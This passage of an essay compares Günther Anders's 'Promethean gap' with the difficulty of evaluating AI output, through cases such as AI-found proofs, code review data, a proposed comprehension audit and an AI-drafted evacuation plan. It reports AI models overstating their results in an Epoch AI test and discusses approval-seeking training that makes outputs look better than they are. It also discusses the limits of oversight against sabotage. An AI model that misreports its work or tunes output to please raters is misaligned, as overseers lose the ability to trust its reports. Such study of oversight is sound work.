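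Some mathematicians have started to wait for a check in Lean before announcing a result. OpenAI had already written out its results in Lean when it announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions, published three results but held back a fourth until Lean had checked it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

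### A new algorithm and three human readers

Experts can sometimes also follow an output that people would not have found. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. Given a network of towns and the cost of each possible road, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. The question was whether a method without random choices could always find such a set in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible roads.

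They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Scott Aaronson quotes the statement on his blog.

A single answer is easy to check. A tree is the cheapest exactly when every unused road costs at least as much as each road on the tree's route between the same two towns, and computer scientists have known since 1992 how to test this in linear time. But the paper makes a claim about every possible network, which testing examples cannot prove, so someone has to follow the argument. Khanna, Putterman and Song were able to, and by simplifying it they made it easier for others to follow. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes through a network, cited their paper before the end of the month and released Lean files for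 its own shortest-path results.

The AI supplied the ideas in this case, but the evaluation gap stayed small because three specialists worked to close it. Such specialists are scarce, and the time they have doesn't increase with the number of papers a model can write.

### Research reports without a certificate

Reports of experiments have no kernel to check them. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI described a test of whether AI could invent a method of training AI (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models a problem for which people had recently found a good method that neither model had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the models would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. The models' write-ups overstated their results.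 Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

Epoch AI had the human result for comparison. A manager with only the write-up would have had to suspect a problem, then repeat expensive experiments to find out how much of it to believe. People could do this, so the shortfall is in time and money rather than ability. The case is also an unusually clear example of the evaluation gap on its own, because a disappointing training method has no victims and imagining its effects more vividly would not have exposed the exaggeration. A company that believed such reports could still build a faulty model, and people might then be harmed by something nobody had evaluated.

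### Code that nobody has time to read

AI produces so much output that checking it has become a daily problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, though approving a result does not require understanding it.

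Bodkin and colleagues examined human review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%. People other than the contributor still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their former level for those changes, and to 36% for changes that did show traces of AI.

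Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention. It is at least as natural to read it as a sign that reviewers are working as hard as ever but falling behind. If they had written the same number of comments while the code grew to 2.83 times its earlier volume, the rate would have dropped to 35% of its earlier level. Comments are also a rough measure, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Public repositories may also differ from the companies' private ones.

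Their remedy is the comprehension audit, a six-stage process in which the people responsible for a piece of work must show an independent examiner that they understand it. The audit does not assess the quality of the code.

1. Auditors with the qualifications of subject experts spend time inside the company learning its systems, much as a new technical employee would.
2. They follow its projects and watch for signs of inattention, for instance a jump in output while review comments fall.
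3. They choose contributions to examine, some at random and some because of such signs. A contribution is any piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment or a new training recipe. It may include hundreds of runs by AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers for all of it.
4. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.
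5. The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. It can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
6. Auditors collect the results, look for trends and revise their standards.

At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way. The auditors ask for good familiarity with findings and their analysis. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can.

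After a failure, the team stops work on the contribution, and the company holds back every release that depends on it until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no penalty. Bodkin and colleagues want a blameless setting in which people have little reason to bluff.

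Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The scheme can therefore detect a company that is losing control of its work, but it would probably miss one sabotaged file, just as random checks miss a single back door.

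A fictional example in the proposal shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a program that scores different versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, they find that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. No one in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the automatic tests had passed. In the other example, an engineer throws out an odd test result for a poor reason, but he can explain what he did and admits that he can't justify it. He passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

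The second verdict may surprise people who want audits to catch bad science, but Bodkin and colleagues keep the test narrow so that a failure always means the same thing. They also answer several objections. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may go easy on it, so the proposal calls for outside supervision of the auditors and, ideally, a legal requirement that stops companies from choosing their own auditors. Staff might be blamed for systems they can't control, which is one reason the consequences fall on the organisation. Competing companies might weaken the audits, and the proposed remedy is again regulation. A secret project could avoid audits entirely, although one that needed a lot of computing power would be hard to hide.

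No company has tried the scheme. The proposed pilot of at least 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's staff time, excluding setup. One goal is for two auditors to agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits don't detect misunderstanding. The method also needs auditors who understand the work well enough to question it. Bodkin and colleagues treat this mainly as a matter of recruitment, but it also requires more of the attention that is already scarce.

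Alpöge's proof was correct, but it would probably have failed such an audit on the day he released it, because he could not have explained all of it. People can judge a proof in Lean without understanding it, because Lean can check it. They usually have no other way to judge a training recipe or a program that ranks models, which is a good reason to insist on understanding those.

The audits would do less about the Promethean gap. Their questions cover how a contribution works, how it fails and how the team reached its results. None covers what the finished system will do to the people who live with it, so a weapons team could pass every audit. Anders said that conscientiousness replaces conscience in modern work, and the audits test conscientiousness. They might still help indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked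 an automated system's output more carefully. If Anders was right that people stop taking in what they have no say over, making a team answer for its work and giving it the power to stop could also make the consequences harder to ignore.

### A confirmed discovery with uncertain effects

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, they named no algorithms and withheld the methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had called for the most sensitive American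 networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Specialists could therefore judge the output, but everyone else has to take their word for it. The public was in a stronger position with the Riemann proof, since anyone with enough computing power could repeat the check. The secrecy is easy to defend, because a public proof of this kind might also serve as instructions for an attack.

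The effects are much harder to assess. They depend on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses, how fast banks, hospitals and governments replace old systems, and how much encrypted traffic outsiders have already stored, hoping to read it later. The range of possible harm is somewhat narrower because the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the news site Bloomingbit.

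Even a perfectly compassionate official would not know how quickly a rival laboratory will repeat the work, so none of this uncertainty comes from a failure to feel. The people in charge also did not react with the indifference that Anders expected. They told the government first, withheld the details and hurried their own repairs, even while describing the danger as remote. Presumably it helped that the harm was of a familiar kind and that they had a replacement ready. People outside that circle may well behave more as he predicted, since they leave encryption to specialists and rarely picture it failing.

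The companies' control over what they publish doesn't extend to what others discover. That month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can count on such findings staying inside one country or a few laboratories.

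## Arguments for one problem and for two

Some of the cases, such as the bomber pilot's and Epoch AI's test, involve one gap without the other. This is evidence against calling the gaps one problem, but one cause can have different effects in different places. The five questions allow a closer comparison, with separate answers for overseers who lack time and those who lack ability.

| | Promethean gap | Evaluation gap, too little time | Evaluation gap, too little ability |
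|---|---|---|---|
| Which capacity falls short? | Imagining, feeling, taking responsibility | Attention | Understanding, judging what is correct |
| Short of output or effect? | Effect | Mostly output | Output, and effects that people can predict only with the system's help |
| Why? | Narrow limits on imagination and feeling, divided work, having no say | More output than people can read, and training that rewards approval | Output beyond every expert, and the same training |
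| Can helpers or machines make up for it? | In part, though people dispute how far | Often | Where a certificate or a capable, honest opponent exists |
| How does failure show itself? | Calm where alarm would be fitting | Errors that a closer look would find | Errors that may never come to light |

People can reasonably disagree about the answers on cause and remedy.

### One faculty ahead of another

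The argument for one problem can start from Anders's own words. He wrote that all the gaps in his 1956 introduction have "die gleiche Struktur" (the same structure), because one faculty is ahead and another lags behind it. His definition of the Promethean gap is also wider than his examples. He defined it as the daily growing failure of human beings to keep in step with the world of their products, without mentioning imagination or feeling. Just before this, he remarked that nothing was more classically surrealist than a computing machine with a person standing in front of it. An overseer facing a proof of several million lines fits both the remark and the definition.

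Anders usually compares two capacities of the same human beings, whereas the evaluation gap lies between a person and a machine. This difference is a possible objection to treating the two gaps as one problem. But people build the machine, so its abilities are part of what people can make. Anders's own list also includes a gap between a product and a person, the one between device and body.

The best argument for treating the two gaps as one problem is that they may share a cause as well as a structure. *Torturing things until they confess* (Schraube, 2005) explains that people who make things can build on what others have made before, while emotion and imagination stay relatively static. Reading and understanding seem to be static in the same way. An engineer can build on every earlier machine but still has to learn to read from the beginning, and has no more hours in the day than engineers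 had in antiquity. This difference would explain both why people's capacity for grief has not kept up with their weapons and why reviewers cannot keep up with code.

But methods of checking accumulate too. The mathematicians who certified the Riemann proof relied on definitions that others had vetted and on programs that could check the whole proof in minutes. Novels and memorials pass on some help with grieving, but each person still has to do the feeling. The proposed cause therefore applies fully to feeling and only partly to judging. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can rely on the proof checker's result. The objection that the checker is just one more product whose result people have to understand applies only to someone who wants to know why the theorem holds.

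Anders's concept may also be so broad that almost anything fits it. He applied it to the gap between economic relations and ideas, between opinions and attitudes, and later between production and need. A child outgrowing her shoes would fit too, as would a new drug that the law doesn't yet cover. Calling the two gaps one problem is true but useless if it means only that something is ahead of something else.

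If the two gaps were one problem, a remedy for one should also narrow the other. Better proof checkers should then help people feel more for the victims of a bomb, which is hard to believe. Practice in moral imagination should also make people better at finding faults in a program. This is a little more plausible, at least for programs that deal with people, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The concept does, however, rule out the natural assumption that whoever can build a thing can also understand it and answer for it. Samuel assumed something close to this about computer programs. Anders denied it for every faculty, and AI supports his view more than the bomb did. But he claims only that the ability to build a thing does not guarantee these other abilities, and the guarantee can be missing for quite different reasons.

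### Responsibility in Anders and Matthias

Both gaps also leave people unable to take responsibility for the effects of what they do. In the Theses, Anders wrote that people should have and use only products whose effects they can take responsibility for, as if these were their own actions. In the Commandments, he told readers to widen their imagination until they could grasp the enormity of their deeds and "accept or reject it". These passages imply that people can take responsibility for a deed only if they could imagine its effects beforehand. Someone who had no idea of the effects can admit to the deed, but has never accepted its effects.

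Matthias described a similar difficulty in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. Matthias explains that in everyday life, responsibility follows control. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, people blame whoever lit it, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. A person can be responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. A machine's manual gives the operator this kind of control by stating what the machine will do.

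Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to answer for them.

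He also described the evaluation gap twelve years before Amodei and colleagues wrote about scalable oversight. He wrote that an expert cannot supervise a machine that has "an informational advantage over the operator", or one that works too fast with too many variables, such as the computer controlling a nuclear power plant. Hospitals would use a lung cancer diagnosis program precisely where they have no experienced pathologist to confirm each result.

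Matthias and Anders drew nearly opposite conclusions. For Matthias, a lack of control excuses people. Anders argued that shifting one's responsibility onto products to stay blameless is the height of irresponsibility. He said the incapacity itself was nobody's fault. But people know that their actions reach far into the future, and in the Commandments he called it "criminal negligence" to act as if they did not. The two men were also thinking of different kinds of ignorance. The makers of the lift could not tell what it would do, while the crew of a bomber can usually tell quite well.

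Later writers doubt that a lack of control excuses anyone. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. An AI agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk, and a company cannot use it as a defence. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Even Matthias allowed that the manufacturer might have to answer for selling the lifts without proper warnings. By 2023, according to The Irish Times (2023), he thought closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which makes sense only if they have a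 good deal of control.

Responsibility is therefore weaker evidence for a single problem than it first seems. A court can make a company pay for what its machine did even if nobody there understands the machine any better or feels remorse. That would deal with much of what worried Matthias but would not address Anders's complaint.

### Opaque machines and a bomb that people understood

Arguments for two problems often begin with the point that the bomb's makers knew how it worked, whereas nobody may know how an AI system arrived at its answer. The usual terms come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible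 to know all this. A program may be opaque in the weaker sense to an engineer who has only an afternoon to study it. A simulation that makes trillions of calculations is opaque to everyone in practice, and Humphreys argues that it is essentially so. He asks how people can evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, and calls this the "anthropocentric predicament".

The contrast with the bomb is less sharp than it looks. Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists began running simulations based on random numbers on electronic computers. ENIAC, one of the earliest such machines, was first used for a hydrogen bomb calculation. The weapon that troubled Anders most therefore came partly from calculations that no one could follow step by step, and the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged how its fuel would behave. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*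 that opacity comes in degrees. Opacity is also much older than computers. Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people long used the word "sympathy" for a mechanism whose beginning and end they could see without seeing how it worked, and that much of what happens in our own brains is hidden from us.

Opacity also matters less if people can test the result. People cannot look inside one another's heads either, as Matthias observes, so they rely on examinations and other tests of behaviour. A proof in Lean can be certain even if the process that produced it is thoroughly opaque. Test explosions showed what a bomb could do, though they gravely harmed people downwind. But no comparable test exists for many AI outputs, such as a strategy whose results will take ten years to appear.

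Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't arise from the observer's limitations, such as a lack of training or a limited mind. Most accounts attribute opacity to these limitations. If Alvarado is right, part of the evaluation gap has a cause missing from Anders's account, which starts from what human beings can and cannot do. The one-problem view cannot easily account for that cause.

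### Whether people can delegate remorse

Someone who uses a reliable calculator doesn't need to repeat the sum. A correct verdict is just as useful when it comes from someone else, and most methods of scalable oversight depend on this. Remorse doesn't seem to work that way, because paying someone else to be sorry wouldn't make the man who dropped a bomb any sorrier himself.

Anders mentions a pilot who had helped to devastate cities without any misgivings. After the war he tried and failed to take in fully what he had done, and fled to a monastery. A year later, American newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Nobody else could take it in on his behalf, whereas a second reader might have found an error he had missed in a document.

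Imagination lies somewhere in between. People often use witnesses, photographs and novels to help them imagine things. Schraube recalls that Anders turned down a professorship at the Free University of Berlin because he felt he had to go to Hiroshima to talk with survivors. They could give him details he would never have thought of, but he still had to listen and picture the events himself. Reading that a committee has imagined the consequences would not help someone in the same way.

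The dispute over whether institutions can take over responsibility goes back at least to the 1950s. *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025) compares Anders with Karl Jaspers, who based responsibility for the bomb on reason and political action. Anders objected, among other things, that this moved responsibility from persons to institutions. But Jaspers's approach has more in its favour than Anders allowed. Governments apologise and pay compensation for crimes that no living minister committed. A hospital committee can stop a dangerous drug trial by applying a rule, even if none of its members feels anything for the patients.

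Institutions can therefore do much of what remorse is good for, such as restraining people and repairing harm. Anders could answer that such rules last only as long as enough people care about the reasons for them. That is probably true, but it requires only some feeling in some people, which is less than he demanded. Delegated checking also leaves some work to people, because somebody has to decide which checker to trust. But that is one decision about a tool that may then check a million files, whereas each person has to imagine suffering for themselves, even when someone else has described it.

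### Experts, and products made to please

Better experts can narrow the evaluation gap, as when three computer scientists verified and simplified an AI's algorithm. Anders, by contrast, maintained that everyone is "equally incompetent" about the bomb, but one of his own examples weakens this claim. In April 1957 eighteen leading West German physicists publicly opposed plans to give the country's new army tactical nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told them they were not competent in such matters and should not meddle, which Anders took as proof of Adenauer's own moral incompetence.

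The editors of the Spanish Theses add that Adenauer had called the tactical weapons harmless, and the physicists answered that each was as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists were correcting a factual mistake, and anyone deciding how frightened to be needed that correction. Their expertise may not have been enough, but it certainly helped. Expertise is also not enough for AI outputs that no expert can follow, since no expert can vouch for them.

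Training on human ratings also pushes AI answers toward what raters like, whereas bombs are not developed to please the people who judge them. Anders's work contains a partial reply, because he knew that people shape products, and the words for them, to win approval. In 1956 he complained that people already arranged real events to go over well on television. In the Commandments he objected to the name "Operation Grandpa" for a hydrogen bomb explosion and to talk of "clean" bombs.

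This reply is limited because the name "Operation Grandpa" did not make the hydrogen bomb itself any harder to understand once a reader saw through it. Training that rewards approval can make the contents of an AI's outputs harder to judge. Anders's account of the bomb includes nothing like this, and this difference is the hardest one to explain on the one-problem view.

### How each gap can widen the other

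Two problems with different causes can still make each other worse. Hannah Arendt wrote in 1958 that if people could no longer think about the things they are able to do, they would need machines to do their thinking for them. Aphelis sets this passage beside the Commandments. On this reasoning, the Promethean gap leads to the evaluation gap, because people who cannot keep up with what they make turn to thinking machines for help and then cannot keep up with the machines' answers either.

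Delegated checking may widen the Promethean gap, because an official who receives a plan marked "verified" has less reason to open it and picture the people in it. In the Theses, Anders described a kind of action in which a person only sets something off, which he considered even emptier than modern work. Pressing one button starts a chain of further triggers, and the person who pressed it never imagined the result. He used the word "schizotopia" for the separation between the place where people act and the place where others suffer. Approving a plan that AI agents will then carry out could fit this description well, and more reliable checking makes it more natural to approve the plan without thinking further. Nobody seems to have measured whether reliable checking has this effect.

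### An AI-drafted plan for evacuating a city

Suppose a storm will flood a coastal city in 24 hours. An AI system drafts an evacuation plan of 900 pages in ten minutes, and the city's emergency director has an hour to approve it. About 60,000 residents have no car, and the city has 300 buses with 50 seats each. The plan relies on this calculation:

people moved = buses × seats × (hours available ÷ hours per round trip).

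With round trips of four hours, the buses can carry 300 × 50 × 6 = 90,000 people, which is plenty. If traffic stretches each round trip to twelve hours, they can carry 30,000, and the other 30,000 stay behind.

Several of the director's capacities fall short at once. She has no time to read 900 pages and may know too little about traffic to judge the four-hour estimate. She may also have no real sense of what it would be like for 30,000 people to be stranded.

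**Does it fall short of the output or the effect?** Anyone can check the multiplication, which is part of the output. The length of a round trip is partly an effect of the plan, because the plan sends everyone onto the same roads. A plan consists largely of statements about its own effects, so the two gaps are closer together here than in a mathematical proof. Another difficulty, which Matthias considered especially important in neural networks, is that nobody can look inside to see what information is missing. The director cannot tell whether the system ever learned that a bridge had closed.

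Imagination can help her find errors. Suppose she follows one couple through the plan. They live on the fourth floor, the lift is out of order and the husband needs oxygen. She finds that the plan assigns nobody to carry him down. She does not need to feel for 60,000 people at once to find this fault, since a single well-chosen case can expose a fault that affects hundreds. Anders's limit of about one person therefore hinders checking a plan much less than it hinders mourning the dead. But she could not learn from any one couple's case that the roads will be full. She would need the totals for that.

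**Why does it fall short?** The director lacks time, and the bus company, the hospitals and the traffic office each know only part of the situation. If developers trained the system on officials' ratings of earlier plans, it may also have learned to write plans that look complete. More time and better training of the system would help with these problems more than with a weak emotional response to large numbers.

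**Can helpers or machines make up for it?** A second AI system could argue against the plan, and a debate might reduce the dispute to the length of a round trip, which an experienced bus driver could then estimate. But suppose one version of the plan would lead to about 100 deaths, nearly all among frail nursing-home residents who would not survive the journey, and another would lead to about 130 deaths, spread across the city. Helpers can confirm both figures and bring in doctors and families, but they cannot supply an agreed standard for choosing between the two versions.

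**How visible is the failure?** If 30,000 people are still waiting at bus stops when the water arrives, everyone can see that something went wrong. If the director signs the first version without thinking about the nursing homes, there may be no error, and the total may even be the lowest available. Anders would still call this a failure. It might also do practical harm, because a director who had pictured the residents on the buses might have asked for a third version that sheltered them where they were.

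If the plan leaves people behind, Matthias's test could excuse the director, who had little control over what the system produced. The city would be harder to excuse under Blycha and colleagues' argument, because stranded passengers are the kind of harm that an evacuation risks. Anders's rule of using only things whose effects one can answer for is of little use to the director, because leaving the plan unsigned also has effects, and people may drown. The rule suits a weapon that nobody has to use much better than it suits an emergency tool.

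### Larger capacities or better instruments

Anders wanted to enlarge what people can imagine and feel, and some writers now propose something similar for AI oversight. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for human oversight without treating it as an ability that people have to develop. They would have schools teach how digital systems shape perception and behaviour, and have doctors, teachers and officials practise on realistic scenarios. In their view, oversight scales when many people in many roles can recognise the moments that need attention. Like Anders, they think human minds cannot keep pace with technology, though they attribute this to evolution in a slower world.

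They expect education to be cheaper and to last longer than rules and audits that need constant revision, but they offer only a theoretical framework, without a trial. Education looks less promising for an overseer who is short of time. In the code repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the output of regular contributors grew at a rate that doubles it about every eighteen months. If a course taught reviewers to read twice as fast without missing anything, growth at that rate would cancel the gain in a year and a half.

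Instruments can keep pace with the systems they check, because a faster computer speeds up both. They work best where someone has already stated exactly what counts as correct. They help much less in deciding what to check for. To notice, for example, that a plan leaves out people who cannot walk, a person needs the capacities that Xie and Cullen want to teach.

Anders had another method that falls between the two. He spoke of "torturing things until they confess", and Schraube explains that he meant studying a device closely to find out how it will make people live. Schraube compares this with the political theorist Langdon Winner's advice to ask what a device presupposes about its users. The evacuation plan might presuppose that everyone has a charged phone and reads the official language. A person can ask such questions without a larger heart or a better computer. Schraube criticizes Anders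 for moving too quickly from people to things and paying little attention to how people experience and use them. That would be a serious mistake here, since bus drivers and nurses may know more about the plan's weaknesses than anyone studying the document.

People can also make the product smaller. Anders noted with some scorn that the builders of "clean" bombs were trying to improve a product by making it do less, but this is often sensible for AI output. The director could ask for a twenty-page plan that she and her staff can discuss in an hour, even if it moves people somewhat less efficiently. It is hard to decide how much efficiency to give up, since more people may die in a flood if the plan is less efficient.

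If residents and drivers rehearse the plan months before the storm season, officials can count the delays and missing stretchers as errors. The officials also meet the man with the oxygen cylinder, which is probably as close as an ordinary city will come to Anders's exercises. A rehearsal addresses both gaps, but it is possible only for things that people can safely try out in advance, and they could never do that with a hydrogen bomb.
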